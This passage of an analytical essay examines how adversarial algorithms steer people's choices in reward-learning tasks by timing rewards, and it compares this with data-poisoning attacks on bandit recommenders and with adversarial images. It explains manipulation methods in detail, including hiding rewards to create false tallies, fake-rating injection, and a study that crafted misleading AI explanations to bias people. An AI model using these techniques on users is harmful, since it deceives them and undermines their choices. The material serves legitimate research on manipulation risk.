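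The academic trials in this comparison also took place in the field, so it does not measure how much a laboratory effect shrinks in the world. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the difference to publication bias, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. The comparison is therefore mainly a reason for caution about published averages. Publication bias is less likely to explain the result of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, which came from a public competition whose organisers released the data for all the algorithms.

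An average also hides differences between interventions. Changing the default answer on an organ-donor form has greatly increased people's willingness to donate, while many other nudges have done little or nothing. A typical nudge is a letter or form that is the same for everyone, whereas a trained adversary searches through many strategies and may adjust to each response. Its designers would keep the best version they found, and the average effect of all attempts would be a poor estimate of how well that version works.

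But adaptation does not explain most of the gap. In the choice-engineering competition, the two versions of the winning algorithm, which reacted to players' choices, beat the leading fixed schedule by only about five points. That schedule moved people well away from 50% without any information about them. The large effect was probably due more to how bare the task was than to the algorithm's ability to react.

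### Whether the players were biased at all

Researchers disagree about whether people's choices in such simple tasks are biased. This matters for the early-warning reading, which often treats steering as the exploitation of human flaws. Dezfouli and colleagues also linked the habits their adversary used to cognitive biases. Many studies fit a version of Q-learning with separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes. They commonly find that people learn more from good news than bad about the option they chose, which researchers call positivity bias. When people also learn more from bad news than good about the option they passed over, researchers call the combined pattern confirmation bias.

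Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, showed that this method can find both biases in a learner that has neither. The learner in question follows Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical rule for updating beliefs on evidence. For an option with a fixed chance of reward, that rule gives the estimate (s + 1)/(n + 2) used above. Godara rewrote it in the form of Q-learning:

Q ← Q + (r − Q) / (n + 3)

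Here n is the number of outcomes the learner has already seen from the option. The learning rate is the same for good and bad outcomes, but it falls as n grows. The first outcome moves the estimate a third of the way toward the result, and the ninety-eighth moves it only a hundredth.

A learner whose learning rate falls in this way switches between options less often. So does a learner with confirmation bias, because it gives more weight to good news about its choice and bad news about the alternative, which pushes its two estimates apart. Standard Q-learning assumes a constant learning rate, so it cannot represent the decline. When researchers fit it to the Bayesian learner's choices, unequal learning rates best match the infrequent switching, and the learner appears biased.

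Godara then compared the models on published data from people who saw the outcomes of both options. After a penalty for extra adjustable parameters, the Bayesian model, which had only one, described most participants best, but not decisively. Its average score was 22.1, where lower is better, and a three-parameter model of confirmation bias averaged 23.3. Scores varied between participants by about ten times the difference between these averages. Without the penalty, the most flexible biased model fitted best. Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian and suggests that they may combine some bias with a falling learning rate.

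Godara also proposes a test that could distinguish the two explanations. After the main task, the experimenter would train people on a third option, then ask them to choose between it and one of the original two. If both original options give a reward half the time, a Bayesian learner's estimates should settle near 0.5, while a biased learner's estimates should diverge. If the third option's chance of reward is set between the two predictions, a person's choice would indicate which kind of estimate they held.

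The answer would help explain why steering works, but steering does not depend on bias. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary also steered artificial Q-learners, although ordinary Q-learning gives good and bad outcomes equal weight. In the experiment by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, the averages imply that people found a reward on roughly 27% of their visits to the target and 21% of those to the other square. A player who kept an accurate tally would also have preferred the target, because the algorithm had hidden many of the other square's rewards.

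Healthy participants in the 2019 study were less likely to repeat a choice just after it paid off. Godara's Bayesian learner would not do this, because every reward raises its estimate. But much of the adversary's power may come from controlling the evidence rather than from exploiting such habits. This gives the sceptics some support, because people outside the laboratory usually have other evidence that can correct a false impression. Even a careful learner can go wrong, though, when one party controls all the feedback.

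### What the bare task takes away from the adversary

An artificial task can understate an effect as well as overstate it, because it can limit what the adversary is able to do. In the two-option task, the adversary could not speak, flatter, frighten or cite other people's choices. Its only information about the player came from a few minutes of clicks, and it had to stay within the reward budget.

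Levitt and List observe in a footnote that people in the laboratory cannot seek advice from friends or experts, but are also safe from sophisticated agents outside it who design institutions to exploit other people's anomalous tendencies. The steering experiments are an exception because they put a weak form of such an agent into the laboratory.

Taking part in an experiment may change how people behave, which could make the measured effect too small or too large. Levitt and List cite a survey in which more than 70% of high-school students thought that a participant in a psychology experiment was expected to be "cooperative" and "alert". An alert participant might catch a trick that the same person would miss while scrolling through a phone at night, so the experiment would understate the effect. It would overstate the effect if participants cooperated by following whatever pattern the task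 seemed to suggest.

In trust games in Costa Rica, chief executives were considerably more trusting than students, so sceptics also cannot assume that people with more experience of real dealings would resist manipulation better. Levitt and List caution that the sums may have been too small for the executives to care about, so the result does not show that they would be easy to exploit in business.

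This reply means that sceptics cannot treat the laboratory effect as an upper limit. It does not show that the effect would be larger outside the laboratory, where the adversary has more means of influence but the person also has more defences. Reasoning alone cannot settle which matters more, but the two readings predict different results that researchers can measure.

| Point of fact | What the early-warning reading expects | What the sceptical reading expects |
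|---|---|---|
| A looser limit on rewards | Clever timing still adds a large effect beyond what the rewards themselves would buy | Most of the extra effect is what the same rewards would buy if offered openly |
| More accurate learner models | Better predictions of people's choices let the adversary steer them further | Steering levels off near the figures already reached |
| Meaningful options, rival sources and a way out | Steering survives, and new means of influence may strengthen it | Steering fades when people have prior views, can consult others or can leave |
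| Direct tests of AI persuasion | AI systems shift beliefs that people already hold, and the shifts last | The shifts are small, or they fade |
| Higher stakes and awareness of the adversary | Many people remain steerable even when they have a lot to lose or have received a warning | People notice what is happening and change their behaviour |

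## What the limit on rewards does to the size of the effect

Without the reward budget, the adversary could pay people to choose the target, which would be an incentive rather than a trick. Dan and Loewenstein point out that this strategy follows from both common sense and Thorndike's law of effect, an old psychological principle that an animal tends to repeat whatever brought it satisfaction. Players would soon settle on the target, and they would be right to, since it could pay them a dollar over 100 trials while the other square paid nothing.

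Each square has 25 rewards, so the target is worth no more than the other square, and a preference for it must come from something other than the number of rewards. The limit almost certainly makes the effect smaller, but without it a large effect would show only that people prefer the option with more rewards.

### How timing misleads when the totals are equal

Suppose that each square's 25 rewards fall on random trials and that a player picks the target on 70 trials out of 100. On any trial, each square has a one-in-four chance of holding a reward, so the player can expect to find 17.5 rewards on the target and 7.5 on the other square. The target gives more rewards only because the player picks it more often. Both squares seem to give a reward on 25% of visits, and someone who kept count would see no reason to prefer either.

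Suppose both sets of rewards fall on the same 25 trials, and the adversary picks trials on which the player is 90% likely to choose the target. The player still chooses the target 70 times, but finds on average 22.5 rewards there and 2.5 on the other square.

| | Rewards on random trials | Both sets on the same 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the target in 70 visits | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Found on the other square in 30 visits | 7.5 | 2.5 |
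| Apparent chance of a reward on the target | 25% | 32% |
| Apparent chance of a reward on the other square | 25% | 8% |
| Total earnings | 25 | 25 |

The player now has good evidence for a false belief and has lost nothing in getting it. The trick works because players see only the result of the square they chose, so they don't see most of the other square's rewards.

A short formula shows what happens to earnings in general. Let p be the player's average chance of choosing the target on trials when the target holds a reward, and q the average chance of choosing the target on trials when the other square holds one. Expected earnings are

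25p + 25(1 − q) = 25(1 + p − q)

If both squares are rewarded on the same 25 trials and no others, p equals q and the player earns 25 rewards whatever they choose. Players can earn many more under other schedules. If the target's rewards all come in the first 25 trials and the other square's in the last 25, a player who switches in time could collect nearly all 50.

The formula also shows that, under an equal budget, the adversary can create a false tally only if it can predict to some extent when the player will choose the target. In the example, the player chooses the target on 70% of all trials but on 90% of the trials that carry rewards. If the adversary could not predict the player's choices, the second figure would also be 70%, and the apparent rates would return to 25% each.

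People act on false impressions of this kind. In an experiment reported in *The road not taken*, participants finished a learning phase overrating one option, by about 14 percentage points in one condition and 9 in the other. When they could choose freely, they at first favoured that option. One group corrected itself much faster than the other, so the damage need not be permanent, but people who avoid an option don't see the evidence that would improve their opinion of it.

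### The Choice Engineering Competition

In 2019, Dan and Loewenstein announced a competition to test whether mathematical models of learning could shape choices better than psychological rules of thumb. They call the use of such models "choice engineering", as opposed to the "choice architecture" of nudges. The competition had separate tracks for static schedules, which fix every reward in advance, and dynamic schedules, which are programs that set the next reward based on the player's choices so far.

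Their announcement included simulations of a Q-learner. It chose the target on 55% of trials when the target's rewards came first and the other square's came last. It did so on 64% of trials under a static schedule optimised for it, and on 70% under a dynamic one. All three schedules had the same limit on rewards, so the differences came entirely from timing.

The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people, each of whom faced a single algorithm, and assigned more participants to the schedules that were doing well. The best dynamic entry was RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), a hand-written algorithm by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues. One of its designers explains in *Behind RaCaS* that the idea came from trying out static schedules on colleagues, who kept saying, "I think I've figured out the logic." The designers began to suspect that players wanted to understand the pattern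 as much as they wanted the rewards.

RaCaS gives players a pattern to understand. During the first 11 trials, every second click on the target is rewarded. The interval then lengthens to every third click, every fourth and, from trial 41 to trial 60, every fifth. After that it shortens again, and in the last 20 trials every third click is rewarded. These rewards are the carrot, and the stick is that a click on the other square suspends the sequence until the player recommits to the target. Ten unrewarded clicks in a row trigger an easier version, presumably before the player gives up.

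The other square must still receive its 25 rewards. RaCaS places them on trials when the target also has a reward, or leaves them to the end of the session. This is similar to the worked example above. A player who has understood that every fifth click earns a reward is unlikely to switch squares just before the fifth click, and that is when the algorithm puts a reward on the other square.

Two slightly different versions of RaCaS, tested on 262 people in total, produced average biases of 70.4% and 69.2%, or 69.8% overall. The overall average was 1.16 standard deviations above 50% (Cohen's d), so players' scores varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one player in eight would have finished at or below 50%.

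The players earned almost exactly as many rewards as they would have by clicking at random. The 95% confidence interval for their average ran from 24.93 to 25.82 rewards, which includes the chance level of 25. People who faced the other algorithms did better, so whether RaCaS left its players worse off depends on whether they are compared with those people or with random clicking.

| Average number of rewards won | Players who chose the target on 40–60% of trials | All other players |
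|---|---|---|
| RaCaS | 28.0 | 24.6 |
| All other algorithms | 30.6 | 28.6 |

Under RaCaS, the less biased players did better partly because many of the other square's rewards were left for the final trials, when anyone still willing to explore could find them. Early luck could also have made some players both less biased and more successful, because finding a reward on the other square gave them a reason to go back to it. The gap of 3.4 rewards is therefore not a clean measure of how many rewards players lost because of the bias.

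It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the false tally. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues subtracted the rewards each player found on the other square from those found on the target and divided by the player's total rewards. The average was 0.49, but a player who chose the target 70 times under random timing would score 0.40 from visiting it more often. Hiding rewards therefore made the target look only modestly better, with rewards on roughly 27% of visits against 21% for the other square. That gap is far smaller than the 32% against 8% in the worked example, yet the bias was just as large.

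Something else probably helped, and the designers believe it was the appeal of the pattern itself. They concede that they cannot tell from their data whether players liked the predictability, enjoyed a feeling of control or found correct predictions rewarding in themselves. Early rewards may also have contributed. A fairer test of their idea would compare RaCaS with an algorithm that assigned the same number of rewards but gave those on the target at irregular intervals.

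The same team's best static schedule reached about 64%, even though it did not respond to the player's choices. It clustered the target's rewards early and relied on the guess that people seldom switch just after a win to hide the other square's rewards. That guess evidently worked well enough here, though healthy participants in the 2019 study with chocolates and crackers tended to switch after a win.

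RaCaS, a hand-written rule, won the dynamic track, but this does not necessarily settle the organisers' question in favour of intuition. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition*, a press release about the organisers' own results, reports success for quantitative models. Both can be true, because a model may have done best among static schedules.

### Attacks that may change the rewards themselves

Computer scientists have studied learners without the protection of such a budget. The learner is usually an algorithm for a bandit problem, in which it must choose repeatedly among options whose average rewards it does not know. One standard algorithm, ε-greedy, picks the option with the best average so far but occasionally tries one at random. Another, UCB, adds a bonus to the averages of options it has seldom tried. Companies use such algorithms to recommend news and place advertisements.

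*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) puts an attacker between such an algorithm and its rewards. The attacker sees which option the algorithm chose and the reward it produced, and can subtract any amount from that reward before passing it on. The attacker wants the algorithm to choose an inferior target option nearly always, while keeping the sum of all the changes to the rewards small.

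The reasoning is easiest to follow if the attacker knows the true averages. Suppose that a rival option pays Δ more than the target on average. Whenever the algorithm picks the rival, the attacker subtracts slightly more than Δ, say Δ + ε, and whenever it picks the target, the attacker does nothing. The rival now looks a little worse than the target. A good bandit algorithm soon gives up options that look worse and returns to them on only about log T of T rounds, so

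total cost ≈ (Δ + ε) × C log T

where C is a constant that depends on the algorithm and the problem. Logarithms grow very slowly. If the number of rounds rises from 10,000 to 100 million, log T merely doubles.

Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker who does not know the true averages can do nearly as well as one who does. The attacker keeps every other option's observed average below the target's by a safety margin, which narrows as evidence about the target accumulates. In a simulation with two options, their attack made ε-greedy choose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

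The attacker could instead raise the target's rewards, but a successful attack makes the algorithm choose the target on almost every round, and the attacker would have to add to the reward each time. With a gap of 0.1 between the options, the additions would total about 1,000 units over 10,000 rounds. Raising the target's rewards thus requires more intervention the better it works, whereas lowering the alternatives' rewards requires less, since the learner tries them less and less. RaCaS and the trained adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues have a similar advantage when they hide the other square's rewards, because the hiding becomes easier as a player settles on the target.

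Later work has strengthened these results. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) describes an attack on UCB in which the total change to the rewards grows only with the square root of log T. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends such attacks to all "no-regret" algorithms, whose average shortfall against the best single option shrinks to zero over time. They include most algorithms a designer would call good learners. These algorithms are vulnerable because they follow evidence that the attacker controls.

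### Where people differ from these algorithms

The result of 9,994 out of 10,000 depends largely on the attacker's freedom to change any reward by any amount after seeing the choice, so it isn't a forecast for human beings. The adversary in the two-option task must set its rewards before the player chooses, can make each one worth only a cent or nothing, and must still give the non-target square all 25 of its rewards.

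Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that such power is unrealistic even against machines. A dishonest restaurant owner cannot rewrite the genuine ratings on an app, but can add false ones from fake accounts. Their attacker may add only a limited number of ratings, all within the permitted range. It can still make the algorithm choose its target nearly every time, using fake ratings whose share of the total shrinks toward zero over time. Once the fakes have pulled a rival's average low enough, the UCB algorithm stops choosing that rival for a period that grows exponentially with the number of ratings the rival has. So limits on the attacker do not by themselves make a learner safe. The proof does require the target's own average to be far enough above the bottom of the scale, because fake ratings cannot make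 rivals look much worse than a restaurant that averages close to one star.

The larger difference is that bandit algorithms of this kind weigh all the evidence they have ever received, so their estimate of a rival option stays low once it has been driven down, whereas people forget and often assume that things may have changed. At the learning rate of 0.77 from the box task of Eckstein and colleagues, a person who put a square's chance of giving a reward at 8% would raise it to about 79% after a single reward, which would undo the adversary's work. At the rate of 0.07 from the button task, the same reward would raise the estimate only to about 14%. How long a false impression lasts therefore depends heavily on whether people think their environment is changing.

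People also don't follow any known formula that an attacker could exploit exactly. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* uses data from 862 people who chose among four options whose rewards drifted over time. Flexible networks captured variation in their choices that basic reinforcement-learning models missed. The theorems also describe what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit, so they give either side little protection after 100 trials.

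Some human habits would help the adversary. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* presents evidence that merely repeating a choice makes people more inclined to make it again, a tendency that ε-greedy and UCB lack. If so, an adversary that gave generous rewards at the start might keep benefiting after it cut them. If RaCaS exploited the pull of a regular pattern, that would be another weakness these algorithms don't share. The theory therefore neither predicts what an adversary could do to people nor sets an upper limit on it.

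### What a looser budget would show

If researchers let the adversary give more rewards to the target square than to the other, the bias would very probably rise, perhaps close to 100%. We would learn little about manipulation from that alone, because a player who moves to the square with more rewards is responding sensibly to an incentive.

The bandit attacks also change the reward amounts, but a reward there usually stands for something else, such as whether a patient recovered or a reader liked an article, and the attacker falsifies the report. Someone who trusts fake restaurant reviews is in the same position as the algorithm. In a laboratory game, the money is itself the reward, and a participant who collects a bonus has really received it. Loosening the budget in the two-option task would therefore test how strongly bonuses influence people.

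Skilful timing does not have to be secret, either. *Dynamic Reward Design* (2025) analyses a firm that wants a worker to come to the office on as many days as possible for the smallest total reward. Under certain conditions, the best scheme lets the worker choose when to start and then gives him a reason to come every day until the end. Uber pays bonuses for consecutive trips, and Starbucks has a similar scheme for its customers. These schemes resemble RaCaS, and a person who strays loses out in both, but the driver knows the terms and can decide whether the bonus is worth the trips.

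Every schedule in the competition gave both squares the same 25 rewards, so no entrant tried a direct incentive. The competition therefore could not have confirmed the suggestion in *Behind RaCaS* that hidden structure can steer decisions "sometimes even more effectively than direct incentives".

An experiment could make the comparison by keeping the total at 50 rewards and varying how they are divided. The target might hold 20, 25, 30, 35 or 40 of them, with the rest on the other square. For each division, one group would meet rewards at random times, without being told the division. A second group would also meet random timing, but the experimenter would announce the division at the start. A third would face an adversary trained for that division. If k is the number of rewards on the target, and B is the average bias, the contribution of timing is

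B(adversary, k) − B(random timing, k)

The announced groups would show how many people the same rewards could win over as an open offer.

With the spread of 17 points found under RaCaS, about 180 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Fifteen groups would need about 2,700 people, fewer than the competition recruited.

No bias can exceed 100%, which limits how much clever timing can add. If the target held 40 rewards and random timing already brought it 90% of choices, an adversary could add at most ten percentage points. A smaller contribution from timing could then be mistaken for evidence in the sceptics' favour, when it was only a result of the limit. A better measure is the number of rewards that would have to move from one square to the other to produce the same bias under random timing. Suppose that under random timing the target needs 35 rewards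 to attract 70% of choices. Clever timing that reaches 70% with 25 rewards on each square would then have the same effect as moving ten rewards to the target. If the target needed only 27, clever timing would be equivalent to moving two rewards, which would be a rather weak effect.

Groups in which the target holds only 20 rewards and the other square holds 30 would be the most informative, because an incentive cannot explain a preference for the square that offers less. If the adversary again managed to place both sets of rewards where the player was 90% likely to choose the target, the player would find 18 rewards on the target and 3 on the other square. That total of 21 is less than the 25 they would find by clicking at random, so the timing would then reduce their earnings as well as mislead them.

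There is some evidence that the timing of rewards, as well as their amount, can affect people's choices. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, part of the reward for a choice came at once and part came later. In the first study, people chose correctly 88% of the time when the better option gave more of its reward at once, but only 53% of the time, close to chance, when the worse option did. A second study found a smaller drop, from 77% to 62%, and neither study used an adversary trained to find the most damaging delays.

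Dan and Loewenstein suggest another variation, in which players see what both squares held after every choice. The adversary could then no longer hide a reward, and an attentive player would learn that both squares hold one 25% of the time. If RaCaS still drew people to the target, the false tally could not be the reason, and the evidence that patterns attract people would be much stronger. If the bias vanished, that would mean the method depends on hiding rewards. Changing the rules to require more rewards would not always give the adversary more freedom. If each square had to hold 100 rewards, every choice would earn a reward and the adversary would have no timing left to control.

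## Whether better models of people steer them further

Under an equal reward budget, the adversary can hide a reward only when it has some idea of what the player will choose next, so a better model of people should allow more steering. Reading the results as an early warning depends on this, since models of human behaviour keep improving. The experiments so far show that an adversary with a badly wrong model loses most of its effect, but not how much an adversary would gain from improving a fairly good model to a very good one.

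### What a wrong model costs

Dezfouli and colleagues swapped their two adversaries, testing the one trained on Q-learners against the learner model of people and the one trained on people against Q-learners. Dan and Loewenstein had run a similar test when they announced their competition. They designed schedules for CATIE, a rival model of choice, and used them on a Q-learner.

| Simulated player | Bias with an adversary or schedule designed for that player | Bias with one designed for a different player | Share of the shift above 50% that remained |
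|---|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to people | 76.4% | 58.1% (designed for Q-learners) | 31% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | 73.8% | 55.2% (designed for people) | 22% |
| Q-learner, dynamic schedule | 70% | 52% (designed for CATIE) | 10% |
| Q-learner, static schedule | 64% | 53% (designed for CATIE) | 21% |

Using the wrong model reduced the shift by between about 70% and 90%. In the static case, it did slightly worse than simply putting the target's rewards first and the others last, which reached 55%.

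All of these players were simulated, though, and no real person faced the wrong adversary. The 58.1% comes from a test on the same network that the human-trained adversary was trained against, which gave that adversary an advantage it would not have with people. The human-trained adversary reached only 70% with real participants, so the true effect of using the wrong model may be smaller than the 18 points in the first row.

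The tests also compare models of two different kinds of player, not a rough and a precise model of the same kind. Dezfouli and colleagues took their Q-learners' parameter values from Dan and Loewenstein's simulations and did not fit those values to the 484 people. An adversary designed for those Q-learners was therefore built on false assumptions about people. Correcting such assumptions improves steering a lot, but refining the model further may improve it much less.

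### How much a perfect model could add

The simulated player in the first row is the adversary's own model, so the model is exactly right, and the adversary reaches 76.4%. With real people it reached 70%, which is 20 points above 50% instead of 26.4, or about three quarters as much. If errors in the model explain the whole difference, and people are otherwise as easy to steer as the simulated players, a perfect model would add about six points.

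The adversary did almost as well against the Q-learners themselves (73.4%) as against the network that imitated them (73.8%). Q-learners follow a short formula that a small network can copy well, which suggests that the larger loss with people came from errors in the model of them. But the Q-learners were also identical in training and testing, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that their human participants may have differed from the people who supplied the training data. They offer the same explanation for the trust game, where the adversaries also did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

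The effect could exceed six points if a more accurate model captured habits that the small network missed and a new adversary exploited them. But people might also prove harder to steer than the small network predicted, because a player can be perfectly predictable and still resist steering.

An adversary that knows two players perfectly can still steer one further than the other because they learn differently. Suppose the first player repeats a choice after a reward and switches when there is none. Each of the target's 25 rewards keeps this player there for one more trial. Each unrewarded visit to the target sends the player to the other square, where the adversary places no reward, so the player returns. Over 100 trials, the adversary's best result is 25 rewarded visits to the target, 38 unrewarded ones and 37 visits to the other square, a bias of 63%. The second player always picks the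 square with the better average so far. After finding one reward on the target and none on the other square, this player never leaves the target, and the bias comes close to 100%.

How far an adversary can steer people also depends on how well it searches for ways to exploit its model of them. Dan and Loewenstein optimised their dynamic schedule against the exact formula of their Q-learner and reached 70%. Dezfouli and colleagues had only an imitation of the same kind of player and reached 73.4%. Model quality cannot explain that difference, so the way the adversary was trained probably does.

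### A rule without a learner model

RaCaS, a hand-written rule based on a hunch, rewards clicks on the target in a regular pattern. It reached 69.8% without any learner model, about the same as the trained adversary. This is limited evidence against the idea that better models of people steer them further, because the two methods were tested in separate experiments with different participants, 262 for RaCaS and 157 for the trained adversary, and nobody has compared them directly. If players' scores varied as much in both experiments, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 points in either direction, so the trained adversary could be three points better or worse than RaCaS.

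According to *Behind RaCaS*, the designers of RaCaS refined its rule through repeated trials in their own laboratory, adjusting when the pattern should lengthen or start again. Each trial showed them how people behave while being steered. The trained adversary lacked this evidence because its learner model was trained only on records of people whom no algorithm was reacting to. Even a little of this evidence may have made up for the designers' lack of a model.

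Those records could hardly have taught the network about the appeal of a pattern such as a reward on every fifth click on the target, because their reward schedules were fixed in advance and could not depend on how many times a player had clicked. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based only on learning from rewards cannot explain why players seemed to value the pattern above the rewards it gave. If they are right, a model fitted to people who had met such patterns might make it possible to exploit this weakness alongside the trained adversary's tactics. This is a good reason to expect some increase in steering from better models, but no one has built such a model for steering.

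### Where the learner model is least reliable

A learner model that predicts ordinary play better may still be inaccurate under covariate shift, because the adversary scores by creating situations that were rare in the model's training data.

Let h be a player's history of choices and rewards so far, and e(h) the model's error in predicting the next choice after that history. If P(h) is how often the history occurs in ordinary play, and S(h) how often it occurs under steering, then

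error during fitting = Σ P(h) e(h)

error during steering = Σ S(h) e(h)

Fitting the model makes the first sum small. A history that almost never occurs in ordinary play adds almost nothing to that sum, so the model can fit well and still be badly wrong about that history. If the adversary produces that history often, the same error can dominate the second sum.

The trained adversary usually opened with a run of rewards on the target. If the 25 rewards fell in random order, the target would have a reward on each of the first five trials in only about one session in 1,400, so a record of 484 such sessions would probably contain no example. The 484 people actually faced uneven schedules, which gave the network some experience of unusual openings, but none of those schedules changed in response to the player's choices.

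Training makes the problem worse because it rewards the adversary for finding the model's mistakes. Suppose the network wrongly predicts that people who have won five times in a row will stay on the target for the next 30 trials without another reward. The adversary will learn to stop giving rewards after five wins, since this saves rewards and simulated players stay on the target anyway, but real players will leave. The adversary learns to exploit both real human weaknesses and errors in the model because it can't tell them apart in simulation.

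A larger network could make steering more or less effective. For the human two-option task, Dezfouli and colleagues used a network with ten internal numbers, the largest of the four sizes they tried. They chose this size by cross-validation, which means fitting a network to most of the records and checking its predictions on the rest. Since the largest size predicted best, an even larger one might have predicted ordinary play better. But the records used for checking also came from ordinary play, so the checks could not show which size would predict best under steering. A larger network is also more flexible, so it could make stranger predictions where it has no data.

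Dezfouli and colleagues propose a remedy in which researchers test an adversary on people, refit the learner model with the new data, train another adversary against it, and repeat until people behave as intended. They "conjecture that the procedure will often converge", but they did not try it, and no published steering experiment appears to have done so since. They also point to methods for learning from fixed records. Some of these keep the adversary close to situations in the records, which makes its predictions safer but rules out unfamiliar reward sequences that might steer people best.

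Researchers could start retraining without recruiting anyone, because the competition's organisers published their data on thousands of people who faced algorithms designed to bias their choices, including the 262 who faced RaCaS. An online platform could retrain even more easily, because its steering would produce new records every day. The laboratory adversary had one attempt and could not learn from it, so its 70% may underestimate what repeated attempts would achieve. But people could change as they got used to the steering, and each new model would then describe how they used to behave.

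### What altered pictures suggest

Vision research offers the closest test of whether better models have larger effects on people. An algorithm changes the pixels of a photograph, within a fixed limit, until a neural network assigns it to a different category. Researchers then ask people what they see. By repeating this with several networks under the same limit, they can compare how much each network's changes affect people.

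*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this with four versions of one network. One had ordinary training, and the other three were also trained, to different degrees, on pictures altered to fool them (adversarial training). The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among nine animal categories. The algorithm could change a picture by up to 30 units, on a scale where two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 units apart.

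Pictures altered with the ordinary network did not make people more likely to choose the intended category. With two of the adversarially trained networks, which are better models of people, they chose it about 60% of the time, after a correction for careless answers, compared with 11% by chance.

The network with a medium amount of adversarial training needed the smallest changes to influence people. The one with the most came second, and the one with the least did worse than blending in a photograph of the target animal.

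Adversarial training resembles the retraining that Dezfouli and colleagues propose, since both expose a model to the situations an adversary creates. It often makes a network less accurate on ordinary pictures, so the improvement that mattered was in accuracy on altered ones. Adversarial training requires much less data collection for vision, because an altered picture of a dog keeps the label "dog", whereas a learner model needs new people to show how they respond to each new way of steering.

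Images still had to be altered about twice as much to disrupt people's answers as to disrupt the adversarially trained network's to the same degree. Gaziv and colleagues infer that models closer to human vision must exist, and they treat their results as a lower bound. This is plausible, but some of their altered pictures contained recognisable features of the target animal. A person who sees a cat's face in a dog's fur and answers "cat" is partly reporting what is now in the picture, much as a player who prefers the square with more rewards is responding to a real difference.

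*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested much smaller changes and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example one altered toward cat and the other toward truck, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. When no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time.

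People therefore showed only about 6% of the network's shift above 50%, whereas people in the two-option task showed three quarters of the effect found in simulation. One likely reason is that the image networks were trained to label pictures, while the learner model was trained to predict human choices. But the two tasks differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only a rough guide.

The same team compared two types of network that were almost equally accurate, at 86.3% and 86.6%. A convolutional network processes a picture by combining small neighbouring patches, while a self-attention network can relate distant parts directly. Pictures altered using the two networks led people to the predicted choice 51.5% and 52.5% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But when participants compared pictures from the two networks side by side, they clearly judged the self-attention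 network's pictures to be more like the target. That network relied more on shape and less on texture, as human vision does.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and that the agreement fell almost to chance after controlling for which images and possible answers the experimenters had selected. This gives reason for caution, because it shows that a model's apparent strength can depend on the design of the test. It does not refute the later results, which used different images and, in the work of Veerabadran and colleagues, extensive controls.

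The research on pictures makes it plausible that an adversary with a better model of people could steer them much further. It can't be used to estimate how much further in the two-option task, where the adversary influences a person through the timing of 50 rewards over a hundred trials and must also predict how the person's memory of those rewards will develop.

### Larger models of human behaviour

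Some models already predict people's choices better than a network with ten internal numbers. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* questions the assumption, common in simple learning models, that the same few running estimates both summarise past rewards and determine the next choice. An adversary might use a model with a richer memory to estimate how long an early run of wins will keep influencing a player. However, the paper is about how people learn and does not test whether its models can steer them.

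Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, takes the idea much further. They fine-tuned a large language model on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Some critics doubt that it reproduces the way people think, even where it predicts their choices. For steering, this doubt matters most when the adversary creates an unfamiliar situation. A model that has captured the reasons for people's choices may still predict well where one that has learned only surface regularities fails. No published experiment appears to have used Centaur to train an adversary and then tested that adversary on people.

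A smaller project has come closer to doing so in another setting. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) fitted models to how people use an AI's advice, for example when they judge whether a sentence is toxic. In one part of the work, the researchers acted as attackers and used these models to design misleading explanations of the AI's predictions, with the aim of biasing people against certain protected groups. Participants then completed 15 tasks with either these explanations or standard ones from SHAP and LIME, two methods that show how much each feature of the input contributed to a prediction. The approach resembles that of Dezfouli and colleagues, but the project did not compare better models of people with worse ones.

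### The missing experiment

A direct test would keep the two-option task and its budget and vary only the learner model. Researchers could fit Q-learning, the ten-number network and a much larger network separately to the records of 100, 500 and 2,500 players who had met rewards in random order. They would then train an adversary against each of the nine resulting models, giving every adversary the same amount of training, and test the adversaries on new people.

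Assuming the 17-point spread found under RaCaS, 170 people per adversary would be enough to detect a three-point difference between the largest and smallest models, averaged over the three amounts of data. That number would also be enough to detect a three-point difference between the largest and smallest amounts of data. It would be too small to show reliably whether a large network helps only when it has plenty of data, although covariate shift makes that likely.

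The experiment should also include one round of retraining, in which researchers replace some of the ordinary training records with an equal number from steered players, so that any gain comes from the kind of data and not the amount. Testing the retrained adversary, its predecessor and RaCaS on 500 people each would bring the total, excluding the people who supplied the training records, to about 2,900, which is fewer than the competition recruited.

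For each adversary, the researchers would need to report both the final bias and how well its learner model predicted the choices of the people being steered. If both rose together, that would provide the evidence of growth that the early-warning reading now lacks. If predictions improved while the bias stayed near 70%, the sceptics would have good reason to think that the limit lies in the task or in people. If the larger models predicted steered players no better than the small ones, an unchanged bias would be little evidence for either view, because the adversaries would not have had better models to exploit.

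## Whether steering by feedback survives in richer settings

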